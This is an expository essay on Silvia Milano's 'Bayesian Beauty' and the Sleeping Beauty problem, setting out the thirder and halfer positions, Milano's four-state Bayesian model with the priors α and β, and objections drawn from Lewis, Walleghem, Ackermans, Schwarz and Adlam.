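# Silvia Milano's "Bayesian Beauty" and the Sleeping Beauty problem

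## The Sleeping Beauty problem and its rival answers

The Sleeping Beauty problem is a puzzle in the philosophy of probability. A person knows that a fair coin toss determines how often she is woken, but when she wakes she cannot tell which day it is. The question is how confident she should then be that the coin landed Heads. In "Bayesian Beauty", published online in 2020 and in the 2022 volume of the journal *Erkenntnis*, the philosopher Silvia Milano answers 1/3, given the starting probabilities she finds most natural. Other starting probabilities lead to 1/2, the main rival answer. She argues that on either choice the sleeper can revise her beliefs by conditionalization, the standard Bayesian rule for learning from evidence.

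On day 0, researchers explain the experiment to Beauty, who reasons perfectly, and put her to sleep. They also toss a fair coin. If it lands Heads, they wake her briefly on day 1 and let her sleep through day 2. If it lands Tails, they wake her briefly on both days, and between the two wakings they give her a drug that erases her memory of the first. Whenever she wakes during the experiment, her last memory is of day 0, and she can't tell from her experience which day it is. On day 3 they send her home. Before she fell asleep, her credence in Heads (her degree of belief in it, from 0 to 1) was 1/2, since she knew the coin was fair. The puzzle is what her credence should be when she wakes during the experiment.

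The problem reached philosophers through Elga's five-page article *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000). Robert Stalnaker had coined the name after seeing similar cases in unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had published a version in 1997, giving an argument for each of two answers without choosing between them. Elga points out that the drug isn't essential, because all that matters is that Beauty believes the set-up is as the researchers describe it.

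A quick argument for 1/2 is that Beauty knew all along that she would wake, so she learns nothing new by waking and has no reason to change her mind about the coin. A quick argument for 1/3 is based on repeating the experiment. In a thousand runs, about 500 land Heads and produce 500 wakings, while the 500 or so that land Tails produce 1,000, so only a third of all wakings happen in a Heads run. The count is correct, but it won't persuade defenders of 1/2, because half of the runs are still Heads runs, and the two sides disagree about whether Beauty's credence should follow the wakings or the runs. Elga's main argument for 1/3 doesn't rely on repeating the experiment.

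### Elga's argument for 1/3

When Beauty wakes, there are three possibilities: the coin landed Heads and it is day 1 (H1), it landed Tails and it is day 1 (T1), or it landed Tails and it is day 2 (T2). If the coin landed Heads, she is awake only on day 1, so her credence in Heads equals her credence in H1.

Elga first compares T1 with T2. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed Tails, she would know that she was in either T1 or T2, which feel exactly alike to her. The objective facts are also the same in both, since both belong to the same history, in which the coin lands Tails and she wakes twice. Elga thinks that even a very weak principle of indifference requires her to divide her credence equally between them. Her credences on learning Tails should match the credences she already has on the supposition of Tails. So before she learns anything about the coin, P(T1) = P(T2).

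Next he compares H1 with T1. The researchers wake Beauty on day 1 whatever happens, so they can wait until that night to toss the coin. Her credence in Heads ought to be the same whether they toss it before or after that waking. Suppose they toss it after, and Beauty knows this. If she then learns that it is day 1, she knows that she is in H1 or T1, and her credence in H1 becomes her credence that a fair coin not yet tossed will land Heads. Surely that is 1/2. Whether the researchers will wake her again tomorrow doesn't affect this. So P(H1) = P(T1).

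All three credences are therefore equal, and since they sum to 1, each is 1/3. Philosophers who accept this result are called thirders.

### Lewis's reply, and the double halfers

David Lewis answered Elga in 2001. He accepted that T1 and T2 deserve equal credence but rejected the comparison of H1 with T1. His argument starts from the undisputed claim that Beauty's credence in Heads is 1/2 on day 0. It adds the premise that only new and relevant evidence should change a credence, which Ackermans (2026) calls the Principle of Irrelevant Evidence in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*. Beauty gets evidence when she wakes, but on Lewis's view none of it bears on the coin. So her credence in Heads stays at 1/2, and T1 and T2 get 1/4 each.

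The difficulty arises when Beauty learns that it is day 1, which rules out T2. Her credences in H1 and T1 were 1/2 and 1/4, and if they keep that two-to-one ratio, her credence in Heads rises to 2/3. If the coin is tossed on the evening of day 1, as in Elga's version, she is now twice as confident of Heads as of Tails about a fair coin that has not yet been tossed. Lewis accepted this. He held that one should match one's credence to a known chance only so long as one has no evidence about how the chancy event will turn out, and that when Beauty learns it is day 1, she gains evidence about the future, namely that she is not in it. Few have been comfortable with this result, which Ackermans calls "a bitter pill to swallow", though many who reject Lewis's position still regard it as coherent.

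Elga and Lewis give different answers, but both think that learning it is day 1 should double Beauty's odds on Heads, from 1:2 to 1:1 for Elga and from 1:1 to 2:1 for Lewis. They disagree about whether her credence in Heads should be 1/2 after she learns the day, as Elga thinks, or when she has just woken, as Lewis thinks. Each then has to accept whatever credence follows for the other moment.

Double halfers hold that Beauty's credence in Heads should be 1/2 both when she wakes and after she learns that it is day 1. Meacham (2008), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Dynamics of De Se Beliefs*, reaches this result by having Beauty distribute her credence in two stages. She first divides it among the ways the world might objectively be, here Heads and Tails, and then divides each share among the days it might be if the world is that way. When she wakes, she can rule out neither Heads nor Tails, so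 each keeps 1/2. If she has no reason to favour either day, the Tails half splits into 1/4 for T1 and 1/4 for T2. When she learns that it is day 1, she still can't rule out Heads or Tails, so the 1/4 on T2 moves to T1 and Heads stays at 1/2.

| | Heads, before sleep | H1 on waking | T1 on waking | T2 on waking | Heads, once she knows it is day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
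| Lewisian halfer | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

More than 25 years after Elga's article, all three positions have defenders. According to Ackermans, most published positions are thirder positions.

### Centred worlds

H1, T1 and T2 are an unusual kind of possibility. Philosophers often model a belief as a set of possible worlds, each a complete way for things to be objectively. But T1 and T2 do not differ objectively, since a complete history of the experiment would be the same whether Beauty is now in T1 or T2.

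Beauty's uncertainty is self-locating, meaning that it concerns where, when or who she is, and it can remain when she knows every objective fact. Milano (2018), in *De Se Beliefs and Centred Uncertainty*, a doctoral thesis whose last chapter is titled "Bayesian Beauty" like the later paper, gives an everyday example. Ann forgot to take off her watch before a shower, and the display has fogged up. She knows which times the watch will show today and in which order, but not which one it shows now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) describes a traveller with a perfect map that lacks the "you are here" arrow.

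A centred world is a possible world together with a marked position in it, in general a person and a time. For Ann, "the world is thus and so, and it is now 7:05" and "the world is thus and so, and it is now 7:06" are different centred worlds with the same possible world. For Beauty, the marked position need only be a day. Two outcomes of the toss and two days give four centred worlds. She sleeps through one of them, "Heads, and today is day 2", and is awake in the other three, H1, T1 and T2.

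Lewis proposed in 1979 that all belief is belief about which centred world one occupies. In the same paper he considered how decision theory would change if centred worlds replaced possible worlds, and expected it to change very little. The Sleeping Beauty problem is the best-known reason to think he was too optimistic.

### Conditionalization and Reflection

Conditionalization is the rule that someone who learns E and nothing else should set their new credence in A equal to their old credence in A given E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes this as a procedure in which credences in the possibilities that E excludes are set to zero and the rest are scaled up by a common factor until they sum to 1. The common factor preserves the proportions between the remaining credences, because if two possibilities both fit the evidence, the evidence gives no reason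 to shift credence from one to the other.

A card from a well-shuffled pack lies face down, and the credence in each suit is 1/4. A friend looks at the card and truthfully announces that it is red. The credences in spades and clubs fall to 0, and those in hearts and diamonds double to 1/2. If the friend had announced black, the credence in hearts would have fallen to 0.

The same card illustrates Reflection, the principle that present credence should match the credence one knows one will rationally hold later. Bas van Fraassen put it forward in 1984. Briggs's *Distorted Reflection* gives a more general form, in which present credence should equal *expected* future credence. Before the friend speaks, the credence in hearts is equally likely to go to 1/2 or to 0. The average is 1/4, which matches the present credence. If it were certain in advance that the friend would announce red, the credence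 in hearts should already be 1/2.

Conditionalization has trouble with centred worlds even when no coin toss is involved. Someone who reads 9:00 on an accurate clock becomes certain that it is 9:00. Rescaling can never raise a probability from zero, so, as Meacham points out, a strict conditionalizer would still be certain that it is 9:00 when the clock reads 9:01. The rule suits hypotheses whose truth doesn't change while the evidence comes in, but the truth of "it is now 9:00" does change. Beauty has the same difficulty, because on day 0 she is certain that it is not day 1. By 2022 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reported a general consensus that conditionalization must be amended or supplemented to cover self-locating beliefs. Double halfers of Meacham's kind amend it explicitly. On their view, learning that it is day 1 changes the ratio of Beauty's credence in H1 to her credence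 in T1 from 2:1 to 1:1. Ordinary rescaling forbids this change, because both possibilities are consistent with what she learns.

Elga raised a difficulty for his own thirder answer. On day 0, Beauty has credence 1/2 in Heads and is certain that the researchers will wake her on day 1. She may even know exactly what the waking will feel like. When they wake her, her credence drops to 1/3, even though, according to Elga, she has received no new information. The drug cannot explain the change, because on day 1 nobody has given it to her yet. If conditionalization allows credences to change only in response to something learned, the thirder's Beauty seems to violate it.

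The thirders' Beauty also seems to violate Reflection. On day 0 she can work out that tomorrow, without any lapse of reason or memory, she will have credence 1/3 in Heads. Reflection therefore requires her to have credence 1/3 already, but the coin is fair and she has no information about how it lands, so her credence should be 1/2. Halfers avoid this problem because their Beauty wakes with the same credence she had when she fell asleep, which is a large part of the appeal of 1/2.

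Elga kept the answer 1/3 and gave up the Reflection principle. He presented the case as a new kind of counterexample to the principle, and explained the drop in Beauty's credence in Heads by a change in how her position in time bears on the coin toss. On day 0 she might be unsure whether it is 1:01 or 1:02, but her credence in Heads is 1/2 given either time, so the uncertainty makes no difference. Once awake, she is unsure whether it is day 1 or day 2, and this matters a great deal because her credence in Heads is 1/2 given that it is day 1 and 0 given that it is day 2. The thirder gives day 1 a credence of 2/3, so the weighted average is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0, which is 1/3. The calculation correctly describes her new credences, but it doesn't show that any rule leads to them from her old ones. Elga accepted this, concluding that the case raises at least one new question about how a rational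 person should update her beliefs.

Much depends on what counts as new information. Elga uses the phrase for evidence that rules out a *possible* world, and by that standard Beauty gets none, since she wakes on day 1 whether the coin lands Heads or Tails. His definition doesn't cover evidence that rules out only a *centred* world, such as "Beauty is awake today", which rules out "Heads, and today is day 2". Milano uses this to argue that the conflict with conditionalization and Reflection is only apparent, because Beauty was sure from the start that she would wake on day 1 but was never sure that she would be awake "today".

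## Milano's model and her case for one third

"Beauty is awake today" can be evidence for Beauty only if it could have been false, so a model of the problem needs a possibility in which it is false. In *Bayesian Beauty*, Milano starts with a model that is too coarse to include one. It contains only the two ways the experiment can go, ws if the coin lands Heads and ww if it lands Tails, where w is a day on which Beauty wakes and s is a day she sleeps through. Since the coin is fair, each has probability 1/2.

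This model assigns a probability to "the coin landed Heads" but not to "Beauty is awake today", which Milano calls W. In a Tails run, W is true on both days. In a Heads run, it is true on day 1 and false on day 2, and ws does not specify which day it is.

### The four states

Milano therefore adds the day to each run, which gives four states. Three of them, ws1, ww1 and ww2, are H1, T1 and T2 under other names. The fourth, ws2, is the day Beauty sleeps through. W is true in every state except ws2.

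Milano argues that ws1 and ws2 exclude each other for someone located in time, because today can't be both day 1 and day 2. It may seem odd to treat them as alternatives, since both come about in a Heads run, one after the other, whereas a die that shows 3 does not also show 5. But Beauty has to form her opinion at a particular moment, so the standpoint of someone located in time is the one that matters.

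The set-up gives Heads and Tails a prior probability (before Beauty takes W into account) of 1/2 each. It does not determine how each half is divided between the days. Milano writes α for the probability that it is day 1 given Heads, and β for the probability that it is day 1 given Tails.

| State | Coin | Today | Beauty | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ws1 | Heads | day 1 | awake | α/2 |
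| ws2 | Heads | day 2 | asleep | (1 − α)/2 |
| ww1 | Tails | day 1 | awake | β/2 |
| ww2 | Tails | day 2 | awake | (1 − β)/2 |

A halfer could object that the coin's fairness applies to the two runs and not to the four states, so Heads might have a different prior once the model includes the days. If Heads had a prior of 2/3, split evenly between ws1 and ws2, then ruling out ws2 would leave 1/3 for Heads and 1/3 for Tails, and Beauty would wake with credence 1/2. Milano replies that if Heads could have different priors in the coarse and refined models, it would be unclear which was Beauty's real prior. She also replies that it is at least as natural to read "the coin is fair" as a statement about the refined model. The second reply seems enough, since a prior of 2/3 for a fair coin would need justification, and nothing in the description of the experiment provides it.

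### What Beauty should believe on waking

If the coin landed Tails, Beauty is awake on both days, so P(W | Tails) = 1. If it landed Heads, she is awake only on day 1, so P(W | Heads) = α. The total probability of W is therefore

P(W) = 1/2 × α + 1/2 × 1 = (1 + α)/2.

Bayes' theorem then gives her credence in Heads when she wakes:

P(Heads | W) = (α/2) ÷ ((1 + α)/2) = α/(1 + α).

The parameter β drops out because learning W rules out only ws2, which leaves the full 1/2 assigned to Tails, however Beauty had divided it between the days. The share assigned to Heads shrinks from 1/2 to α/2.

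The answer now depends only on α, rising from 0 to 1/2 as α rises from 0 to 1. It is 1/5 at α = 1/4 and 1/3 at α = 1/2. Whatever the value of α, waking gives Beauty no reason to become more confident of Heads.

β matters again if the researchers tell Beauty more. Suppose they tell her that it is day 1. Only ws1 and ww1 remain, with priors α/2 and β/2, so

P(Heads | day 1) = α/(α + β).

If they instead tell her that this is her last waking, only ws1 and ww2 remain, and her credence in Heads becomes α/(1 + α − β).

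### Why α and β should be 1/2

Milano sets both parameters to 1/2, which she calls the most natural choice. Beauty doesn't know what day it is, so Milano proposes to treat "today" as if a random device, which she leaves unspecified, had picked it from the two days of the experiment. The experiment lasts two days whether the coin lands Heads or Tails, and before Beauty takes any evidence into account, she has no reason to think one day more likely than the other. The principle of indifference therefore assigns each day a probability of 1/2.

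All four states then have probability 1/4. Beauty is awake in three of them, so P(W) = 3/4. Heads is true in one of those three, so P(Heads | W) = 1/3.

The principle of indifference is controversial, but Milano doesn't try to defend it in the article. She remarks only that times come one after another in a line, which makes it intuitive to weight the two days equally. In her doctoral thesis, she adds that the best-known paradoxes arise when people apply the principle to uncountably many possibilities, and here there are only four. She also considers the objection that the principle derives precise numbers from ignorance. She replies that Beauty should use objective probabilities for the days if she has them, but she has none, and she can't answer the question without some prior. This is a good reason for Beauty to have a prior, but a weaker reason for that prior to be uniform over *days*,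 since someone who was indifferent only between the days on which Beauty wakes would set α to 1.

Better support for setting α = β = 1/2 comes from the answers this gives to the further questions. Beauty's credence in Heads is 1/2 if she learns that it is day 1, and also 1/2 if she learns that this is her last waking. Both answers seem right, because every run has exactly one first waking and exactly one last waking, however the coin lands. They also determine the parameters, since the formula for day 1 gives 1/2 only if α = β, and the formula for the last waking gives 1/2 only if α + β = 1. Anyone who accepts both answers and the rest of the model must therefore accept α = β = 1/2, without any appeal to indifference. A Lewisian halfer will reject both answers, having already accepted a credence of 2/3 in Heads on learning that it is day 1.

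### Two principles of indifference

Elga applied indifference later, after Beauty wakes. Milano states his "highly restricted principle of indifference" formally in her thesis. Under this principle, two centred worlds must have equal probability *given* a person's evidence *E* if they belong to the same possible world, she cannot tell them apart by how things seem to her, and both are compatible with E. The states ww1 and ww2 meet these conditions, so Beauty must give them equal credence when she wakes.

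Milano thinks this gets Bayesian reasoning backwards. A Bayesian starts with priors, learns something, and uses both to work out her new, or posterior, probabilities. The restricted principle fixes a feature of the posterior probabilities whatever the priors were. Milano uses indifference only to help choose the priors. She regards that as legitimate because a Bayesian has to choose them somehow and the set-up doesn't fully determine them.

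The contrast is less deep than Milano makes it sound. Conditionalizing on W scales ww1 and ww2 up by the same factor, so they are equal afterwards if and only if they were equal before. For someone who conditionalizes, Elga's requirement that the posteriors be equal is therefore also a requirement that the priors be equal, with β = 1/2. Milano sets β to the same value and agrees that the restricted principle mostly gives plausible results, but she disputes its justification.

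Elga's two steps, P(T1) = P(T2) and P(H1) = P(T1), are β = 1/2 and α = β in Milano's notation. If the first step fails, so does his derivation. Milano's derivation of 1/3, however, does not use β, so rejecting the restricted principle does not by itself undermine it.

But Milano needs α = 1/2, which the restricted principle alone cannot establish. The states ws1 and ws2 belong to the same possible world, but Beauty is awake in one and asleep in the other, so they are not indistinguishable to her. Only a principle that applies before she takes account of being awake can treat them alike. Milano avoids a contested assumption about two wakings, but she has to make a bolder one about a waking and a day of sleep.

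### A visitor who does not know the day

Milano's random device is imaginary, but *Stunned by Sleeping Beauty* (Walleghem, 2024) adds a real one to the story, without discussing her paper. It introduces an outsider, Prince Probability, who knows the rules of the experiment but not what day it is. The prince walks into Beauty's sealed laboratory and sees whether she is awake.

If each waking lasts an hour, Beauty is awake for one of the 48 hours in a Heads run and two in a Tails run. The prince is therefore twice as likely to find her awake given Tails, and if he does, his credence in Heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The length of the wakings doesn't affect this result, because it cancels out of the ratio. If he finds her asleep, his credence in Heads rises by an amount that does depend on the length, to about 0.505 for one-hour wakings and about 0.926 for 23-hour wakings.

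A second version of the story, with two identical laboratories, is closer to Milano's four states. If the coin lands Heads, only one laboratory contains Beauty. If it lands Tails, the experimenters put a copy of her in the other. The prince opens one laboratory at random. He finds a Beauty with probability 3/4, and if he does, his credence in Heads becomes 1/3. If the laboratory is empty, he knows that the coin landed Heads. The laboratories correspond to Milano's days, and the empty laboratory to ws2.

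Walleghem also considers a biased coin that lands Heads a quarter of the time. The prince then finds a Beauty with probability 7/8, and if he does, his credence in Heads becomes 1/7. Milano's calculation also gives 1/7 if the prior for Heads is changed from 1/2 to 1/4 and α stays at 1/2. So the method does not simply count three possible wakings and give each a third.

The prince's credences should be uncontroversial, but whether Beauty should share them is a harder question. Walleghem argues that she should, because the prince chooses his door without regard to the coin, so his arrival tells her nothing useful. If she agrees with him once he is in the room, she must have had credence 1/3 before he came.

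A Lewisian halfer can reply that Beauty and the prince are not in the same position, because he might have found her asleep or the room empty, and she could not have observed either. But the halfer must then accept that even if Beauty and the prince tell each other everything they know about the experiment, he will still have credence 1/3 in Heads while she has 1/2.

### The state Beauty cannot observe

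A halfer can reply that ws2 should not be among Beauty's possibilities, which is also the obvious objection to Milano's model. Beauty is unconscious in ws2, so she can never learn that she is in it, and any evidence she has while awake rules it out.

Milano calls ws2 a "blind" state and argues that people routinely give such states positive probability. Someone buying travel insurance, for example, gives some small probability to the plane crashing and killing her, although she will never be able to learn that it has happened. Milano also separates including ws2 in the model from giving it positive probability, two steps that are conflated in the complaint. One can include ws2 because it is logically possible and still give it probability zero. That amounts to setting α = 1, so the model itself does not rule out Lewis's answer.

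The insurance example can support more than Milano uses it for. Suppose the traveller doubts how well the airline maintains its planes, and then she lands safely. Her survival is at least slight evidence that the maintenance was good, because she was more likely to survive if it was. It would be strange to dismiss this evidence just because she couldn't have observed her own death. So Beauty's being awake can also count as evidence, even though she couldn't have noticed being asleep.

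The analogy is limited because the crash and the safe landing belong to different possible worlds, only one of which happens, whereas ws1 and ws2 both happen in a Heads run. Beauty knew beforehand that she would pass through both if the coin landed Heads. The traveller might not have survived, but it is less clear in what sense Beauty, awake on day 1 of a Heads run, might have been in day 2 of the same run instead. Milano's picture of a randomly selected day provides such a sense, but a halfer can reject that picture. The insurance example removes one reason for giving ws2 a probability of zero, but giving it 1/4 needs a separate argument.

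### What Beauty learns when she wakes

With ws2 in the model and α = 1/2, Milano can quantify her answer to Elga, who held that Beauty's credence changes without new information. Beauty is certain that she would wake on day 1, so P(W | day 1) = 1, but the unconditional probability of W is only 3/4.

"I am awake and it is day 1" rules out ws2 and ww2, one state from each run, so the probability of Heads stays at 1/2. "I am awake today" rules out only ws2. Heads loses half of its probability and Tails loses none, so rescaling gives Heads a probability of 1/3. When Beauty wakes, she can learn only this second, weaker piece of evidence, so her credence in Heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

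Milano's conclusion that Elga's argument "cannot be right" is too harsh, because Beauty receives no new information as Elga defines it. If Milano's model is right, Elga's mistake was to think that the change in her credence was therefore a puzzle for the usual updating rules. Evidence can remove part of a possible world's probability without ruling out any world, and conditionalization handles this in the ordinary way, provided that Beauty has the priors Milano gives her.

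### Why Reflection does not require 1/3 on day 0

Milano answers the charge that the thirder's Beauty violates Reflection by arguing that the principle has exceptions which philosophers recognised on other grounds. A person need not match her current credence to her future credence if she expects to lose relevant memories in the meantime. She also need not do so if she both will not know, at the later time, that it has come and would change her credence on learning that it had.

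The memory exception doesn't apply, because on day 1 Beauty has forgotten nothing. But both conditions of the other exception hold. On day 1 she doesn't know that it is day 1, and if she found out, her credence in Heads would go from 1/3 to 1/2. In the terms of *Stopping to Reflect* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane 2004), day 1 is not a "stopping time" for her. The paper considers a case in which the later time has arrived, but the person still assigns a probability strictly between 0 and 1 to its having arrived.

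An example without sleeping drugs shows why some such exception is needed. A woman plans to follow the weather forecasts all day. She can be nearly sure that her confidence in rain will peak above its current level, but she shouldn't raise it now for that reason. She won't recognize the peak when it comes, and if somebody told her, she would become less confident of rain.

Milano points out that the exception also covers the Lewisian halfer. On that view, Beauty also doesn't know on day 1 that it is day 1, and learning it would raise her credence in Heads from 1/2 to 2/3. Her credence stays the same from day 0 to day 1, but Reflection doesn't require this. This removes much of the advantage halfers seemed to have over thirders on this point.

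The more general form of Reflection, on which present credence should equal expected future credence, accounts for the thirder's drop from 1/2 to 1/3. In Milano's model there is a 3/4 probability that Beauty is awake today, in which case her credence in Heads should be 1/3. There is a 1/4 probability that she is asleep today, and if she could somehow register that, her credence in Heads should be 1. The average is 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2, the credence she started with. Walleghem's prince, who opens one of the two laboratories, might end up with either credence, so for him the possible fall to 1/3 is balanced by a possible rise to 1. Beauty only ever experiences the fall, because she is asleep in the case where her credence would rise.

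## Whether halfers differ only in their priors

In Milano's model, Beauty's credence in Heads on waking is α/(1 + α), which is 1/3 if α = 1/2 and 1/2 if α = 1. Milano concludes that the rival solutions disagree only about priors. This follows partly from her decision to consider only solutions that keep conditionalization, since people who agree about the possible states, the evidence and the rule for learning from it can disagree only about priors. Her claim is informative only if the halfers in the literature share these assumptions. Lewis does, but most double halfers do not.

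### Lewis's prior

Lewis's view corresponds to α = 1 and β = 1/2. The waking states ws1, ww1 and ww2 have prior probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and ws2, the day Beauty sleeps through, has a prior of 0. Since P(W) = 1, Beauty learns nothing by waking, and conditionalization gives Heads the same probabilities as Lewis does, 1/2 when she wakes and 2/3 when she learns that it is day 1.

The reasoning behind this prior, as Milano reconstructs it, is that Beauty observes a day only if she wakes on it. If the coin lands Heads, she can only observe day 1, so day 2 should get no share of Heads. Milano objects that Beauty would then be certain of being awake today, and would remain certain on the supposition that today is day 2:

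P(W | day 2) = (1 − β)/(2 − α − β) = (1/2) ÷ (1/2) = 1.

Yet Beauty knows that she will sleep through day 2 if the coin lands Heads, so Milano thinks this probability should be 1/2, the same as the probability of Tails. Milano also finds the prior inconsistent in spirit, because it treats the day as a random draw from the run's two days if the coin lands Tails but not if it lands Heads.

A halfer can answer both complaints by restricting the prior to days that Beauty can observe. "Given that today is day 2" then means "given that the day I am observing is day 2", in which case she is certainly awake. This doesn't contradict the set-up, because Lewis still gives probability 1/2 to the claim that the researchers wake Beauty on day 2. That claim is equivalent to Tails, and its truth doesn't depend on what day it is now. The halfer also treats the two runs alike, because in each the day is a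 random draw from the wakings, although a Heads run has only one.

The two sides therefore carry out the same steps in a different order. Milano gives Heads 1/2 and then removes ws2, and with it half the probability of Heads, while the halfer removes ws2 first and then gives Heads 1/2. Milano's order fits better with the idea of a prior as a credence held before any evidence, since Beauty finds out that she is awake. Still, the disagreement is about priors, as Milano says.

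Ackermans describes a version of the experiment that makes the halfer's order hard to defend. Beauty has a lucid dream early on each day, before the researchers either wake her or leave her asleep. She can reason in the dream, but she doesn't know which day it is and can't yet rule out ws2. She learns nothing about the coin from the dream, so by Lewis's principle about irrelevant evidence her credence in Heads is still 1/2. That 1/2 includes some credence in ws2, which she can rule out when the researchers wake her, so her credence in Heads then falls below 1/2. If she also thought the two days equally likely and independent of the coin, it falls to 1/3.

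One reply is that conditionalization applies only when a person could have learned the opposite, and Beauty can never learn that she is in ws2, only that she is not. The philosopher Darren Bradley made this point in 2003 against a similar case. Ackermans responds with a case in which a person has no idea which day of June it is. Someone tosses a coin out of her sight, and if it lands Heads on any day but June 1, she will die within five seconds. She survives, which leaves only one of the 30 Heads possibilities but all 30 Tails possibilities, so conditionalization gives Tails a probability of 30/31. The rule that would defend Lewis's position keeps Heads at 1/2 and assigns all of that probability to "Heads, and it is June 1", which is absurd.

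The halfer can still insist that the original Beauty has no dreams. But then a dream that carries no information about the coin affects what she should believe after it ends. Ackermans thinks anyone who accepts this must deny that evidence alone determines which credences are permissible.

### How much the day 2 test proves

Suppose a halfer accepts Milano's requirement that P(W | day 2) be 1/2. The formula gives 1/2 when 2(1 − β) = 2 − α − β, which simplifies to α = β. The shared value need not be 1/2, but it must be below 1, since otherwise day 2 has probability zero and the formula is undefined.

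With α = β = 4/5, for example, P(W | day 2) = (1/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1/2, as Milano wants, but Beauty's credence in Heads on waking is (4/5) ÷ (9/5) = 4/9. With α = β = 99/100, it is 99/199, or about 0.497. The test rules out a credence of exactly 1/2 but allows credences as close to 1/2 as one likes. To get 1/3, Milano needs one of two assumptions that a Lewisian does not accept: either Beauty is indifferent between the days, or her credence in Heads should be 1/2 if she learns that this is her last waking. With α = β = 4/5, the latter credence would be 4/5.

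Lewisians can also reject the test itself. In a 2023 blog post, *Wilhelm and Lando on centred credence and chance*, Schwarz, writing as a halfer, discusses an argument whose two premises entail that Beauty's credence in Heads on waking is below 1/2. The first premise is that she can't be sure that it is day 1, and the second is that her credence in Heads given day 1 should be 1/2. Schwarz replies that halfing is a consistent position, so the premises can't both be common ground. Most halfers deny the second.

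Schwarz takes the same position on a variant by Michael Titelbaum. The researchers toss the usual coin on the evening of day 1, and on the evening of day 2 they toss another fair coin that affects nothing. When Beauty wakes, how confident should she be that *today's* coin will land Heads? The obvious answer is 1/2, which a thirder gets by adding the 1/3 on ws1 to half of the 1/3 on ww2. With Lewis's figures, the sum is 1/2 plus half of 1/4, or 5/8. (Schwarz gives the halfer's figure as 1/3, apparently a slip, since he also notes that it has to be above 1/2.) Schwarz admits that naive intuition favours 1/2 here, but he rejects that answer.

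In Milano's notation, today's coin gets probability 1/2 exactly when α = β. The same condition holds for Heads given day 1 and, provided that day 2 has nonzero probability, for being awake given day 2. All three cases therefore raise the same problem for Lewis, which is whether to accept α = β. A halfer who has already rejected that equation takes on no new commitment by rejecting it again.

### Whether reason requires any prior at all

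Adlam (2024) argues in *Against Self-Location* that the probability axioms are the only rational constraint on some self-locating credences. She starts with someone who wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is. A biological process determined when this person woke, and they woke at only one time in each possible world, so the candidate times belong to different worlds. Adlam calls this uncertainty only superficially self-locating. In purely self-locating uncertainty, all the candidates belong to one possible world, and no process places the person in one position instead of another.

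On Adlam's account, the principle of indifference works for dice and dropped needles because it is a reasonable guess about the symmetries of the process that produces the outcome, and experiments can check that guess. Where no process selects a position, there are no such symmetries to guess at.

Success in betting can't fill the gap either. Adlam imagines five copies of a person who receive the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, sleep for a year on food rations proportional to their numbers, and then bet on which number they have. If they want the greatest total winnings, they should all bet on 1. If they care about each copy in proportion to its mass, and the best-fed copy outweighs the two smallest together, they should all bet on 10. Which credences lead to the best bets depends on their goals, and running the experiment would not show that either goal was right.

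Adlam's argument bears directly on the imaginary random device that Milano uses to set α and β, though Adlam does not apply it to Sleeping Beauty in detail because that case mixes both kinds of uncertainty. The parameter β fits Adlam's definition of the pure kind, because ww1 and ww2 belong to one world and feel the same. The parameter α does not quite fit, because Adlam requires the positions to be subjectively identical and Beauty experiences nothing in ws2. But the reason for doubting indifference still applies, since no process selects ws1 over ws2.

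If α is a free choice, Beauty may rationally wake with any credence in Heads from 0 to 1/2. Milano mentions the possibility of replacing the single prior with a range of priors but doesn't pursue it. If Beauty admitted every value of α, her answer would be the whole interval from 0 to 1/2. That would support Milano's view that the dispute is about priors, but it would also make the dispute impossible to settle.

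Adlam herself draws a different conclusion, favouring double halfing in a footnote. She thinks reason may dictate how to divide credence among possible worlds, and that each person is then free to divide each world's share among the positions in it. An arbitrary choice about positions should not affect what one believes about a coin. To ensure this, Beauty needs a way of updating that keeps α from affecting her credence in Heads, not just a particular value of α.

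### Double halfers inside and outside the model

In Milano's model, only one prior gives the double halfer's credence of 1/2 in Heads both on waking and on learning that it is day 1. Beauty's credence in Heads on waking, α/(1 + α), is 1/2 only if α = 1. Her credence on learning that it is day 1, α/(α + β), is then 1/(1 + β), which is 1/2 only if β = 1. The prior probability of day 1, (α + β)/2, is therefore also 1, so Beauty wakes up certain that it is day 1.

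| | α | β | P(W) | Heads, on waking | Heads, given day 1 | Heads, given last waking | Awake, given day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Lewisian halfer | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Double halfer who conditionalizes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | undefined |

Milano points out that this certainty conflicts with the stipulation that Beauty doesn't know what day it is. In her thesis, she adds two more problems. If the researchers tell Beauty that this is her last waking, she becomes certain of Heads, because day 1 is her last waking only if the coin lands Heads. If they tell her that it is day 2, her credence in Heads is undefined, although it should be 0.

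According to Schwarz, Patrick Hawley (2013) denies that Beauty must be unsure whether it is day 1. Ackermans calls the view that she should be sure of it "steadfast halfing". A serious problem for this view is that in a Tails run Beauty wakes on day 2 with the same evidence she had on day 1, so she is again certain that it is day 1, and she is wrong.

Most double halfers do not hold this view. Milano cites Meacham and Cozic as double halfers and says that α = β = 1 recovers their solution, but it recovers only their two answers about the coin. Meacham lets Beauty split her credence in Tails evenly between the days, and Cozic's *Imaging and Sleeping Beauty* explicitly assumes that she does. Both therefore start from the same waking credences as Lewis. They reach a different answer once Beauty learns it is day 1 because they reject conditionalization on that information.

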